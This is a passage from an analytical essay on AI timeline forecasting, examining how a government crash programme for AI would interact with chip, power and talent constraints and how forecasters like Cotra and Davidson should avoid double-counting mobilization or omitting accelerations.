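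In "IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster", a 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner considered how far chip plants would limit a mobilization. AI chips then took up less than 10% of TSMC's most advanced production, so a government could in principle have multiplied their output tenfold by diverting capacity from phones and laptops. He projected that the share would reach about 25% by 2026, which would leave room for at most a fourfold increase. Going further would require new plants at about $20 billion each, and TSMC had taken five years to double its capacity. Advanced packaging and memory were tighter limits in 2024, though he thought them easier to expand. The premise that chip plants limit a mobilization holds up well, and it gets stronger every year as the AI boom leaves less capacity to divert.

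**Power.** Aschenbrenner expected power to be the tightest constraint, but called the obstacles in the United States "entirely self-made", meaning mostly permits and climate commitments. He estimated that about 1,200 new gas wells could fuel a 100-gigawatt cluster, and that 40 rigs could drill them in under a year. The turbines would be harder to get. Events have partly supported his view. Meta plans a single 7.5-gigawatt site, about as much as Epoch's whole state project, and American developers have over 250 gigawatts of new gas capacity in development, according to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. Some of these plans may fall through, and combined-cycle gas plants take about two years to build. Still, power seems a weak reason to expect lopsided shocks, since a government, unlike a company, can waive its own permits.

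**Talent.** In "The Project", chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner imagines a core team of a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site. Merging rival laboratories would stop them solving the same problems separately, but it wouldn't create more experts. The vetting, monitoring and limits on leaving that he describes would surely drive some experts away. Harms adds that political chaos could make foreign engineers less willing to work in America. The supply of experts is a real limit today, but it matters less as AI takes over more of the research, an effect Davidson's model represents.

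The main reply to the lopsidedness argument is that war and rivalry have raised research spending very quickly before. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and the United States founded NASA the next year, which received 4.4% of the federal budget by 1966, according to a16z's *American Dynamism*. Aschenbrenner points to the spring of 2020, when Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP within weeks.

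These cases show that a frightened government can spend money quickly, but not that chip production can grow quickly. Much of the pandemic money went to households and businesses, which needed no new factories to receive it. Governments also take time to become frightened. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb in 1939, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Leo Szilard, one of the physicists who had pressed for it, thought official sluggishness had delayed the work by at least a year.

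Private AI spending is already growing at a wartime pace. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies' investment rose 84% in a year, well above most of the growth rates that Davidson took from wartime munitions and the space race. A crash programme would have to increase spending even faster to add an acceleration.

Harms is probably right that delays can be larger than accelerations, mainly because of chip plants and because an acceleration can't save more time than remains. But he doesn't say how often each kind of surprise happens, and a likely small acceleration can matter more than an unlikely large delay.

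### Counting mobilization once

A reader of Cotra's report might take four years off the 2052 median because they think the United States may well launch a new Manhattan Project. By the calculation above, that implies a training run in 2048 costing more than $3 trillion, between 6% and 7% of that year's GDP. Cotra had already used the Manhattan and Apollo projects to set her spending ceiling, so the reader has assumed a project many times larger than the one they had in mind.

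To avoid this, compare the programme with what the model already spends on its largest run in the year the forecast gives for arrival:

years gained = log₁₀(programme's spending / model's spending) / g

If the programme spends less than the model does, the gain is zero.

Cotra's and Epoch's percentages of GDP measure different things. Cotra's 1% is the cost of computing time for one training run. Epoch's 0.8% a year buys chips that last about four years, and the training run uses them for only 100 days. Three years of spending at $244 billion a year buys $732 billion of chips, and using them for 100 days costs about 7% of that, or $50 billion. That is under 0.2% of GDP, far below Cotra's ceiling, so an Apollo-sized project does not bring the 2052 date forward.

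The same project does bring Cotra's early dates forward. Her model gives a 10% chance of TAI by 2031, when her spending path assumes $8 billion for the largest training run. Fifty billion is about six times as much, or 0.8 orders of magnitude more. At 0.37 orders of magnitude a year, this makes the 10% date about two years earlier, 2029, provided the project starts at once.

| Model | Mobilization already inside | What a reader can still add |
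|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Ceiling set from wartime and space megaprojects | A jump in the early years; spending above 1% of GDP |
| Davidson | Investment surge at wake-up, with growth rates partly from wartime data | A programme before wake-up; a sudden jump in research budgets |
| Direct Approach | Nothing explicit; the ceiling is a tentative judgment | The whole programme, up to the ceiling |
| GATE | A planner who spends about $20 trillion a year from the start | Nothing for a crash programme |

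If a modeller took a growth rate or a ceiling from munitions, the Apollo programme or the atomic bomb project, the forecast already includes mobilization, even if the word never appears. A trend fitted to the years since 2023 likewise reflects today's investment boom, including any part of it driven by rivalry with China.

### Delays without accelerations

The opposite mistake, omitting accelerations, is at least as common, since most lists of shocks contain wars, bans and depressions but no crash programmes. Forecasters can guard against this by pairing each delay with an event that would push the same input the other way. A chip war can be paired with a state drive to build chip plants, a ban on large training runs with a forced merger of the companies that do them, and a depression with an even bigger boom. Each event needs its own probability, size and check against the model. Some of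 these estimates will be close to zero, but writing them down shows that the forecaster considered them.

Leaving out accelerations can matter even when they are small. In the earlier example, a system is due in exactly 10 years, with a 2% annual chance of a shock that delays it by five years, so the mean is 11 years and the median is 10. Suppose there is also a 70% chance that a state project begins early enough to save 1.2 years. That probability is high, though Aschenbrenner would call it low, since he expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. The median falls to 8.8 years and the mean to about 10.1. The delays still make the average later than the most likely date, as Harms argues, but a forecaster who counted only delays has a median more than a year too late. The project would have to be about 76% likely to bring the mean back to 10.

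Delays and accelerations can also share a cause. Berg and Ho note that a national project may be most likely during a war over Taiwan, which would strengthen the case for the project while cutting off its chips. A simulation should therefore make a national project more likely in runs where the war happens, rather than drawing the two events independently. Pooling the surviving chips recovers seven or eight months, which is most of the one-year delay from a 20-month chip shortage but very little of the nine-year delay from a 15-year shortage.
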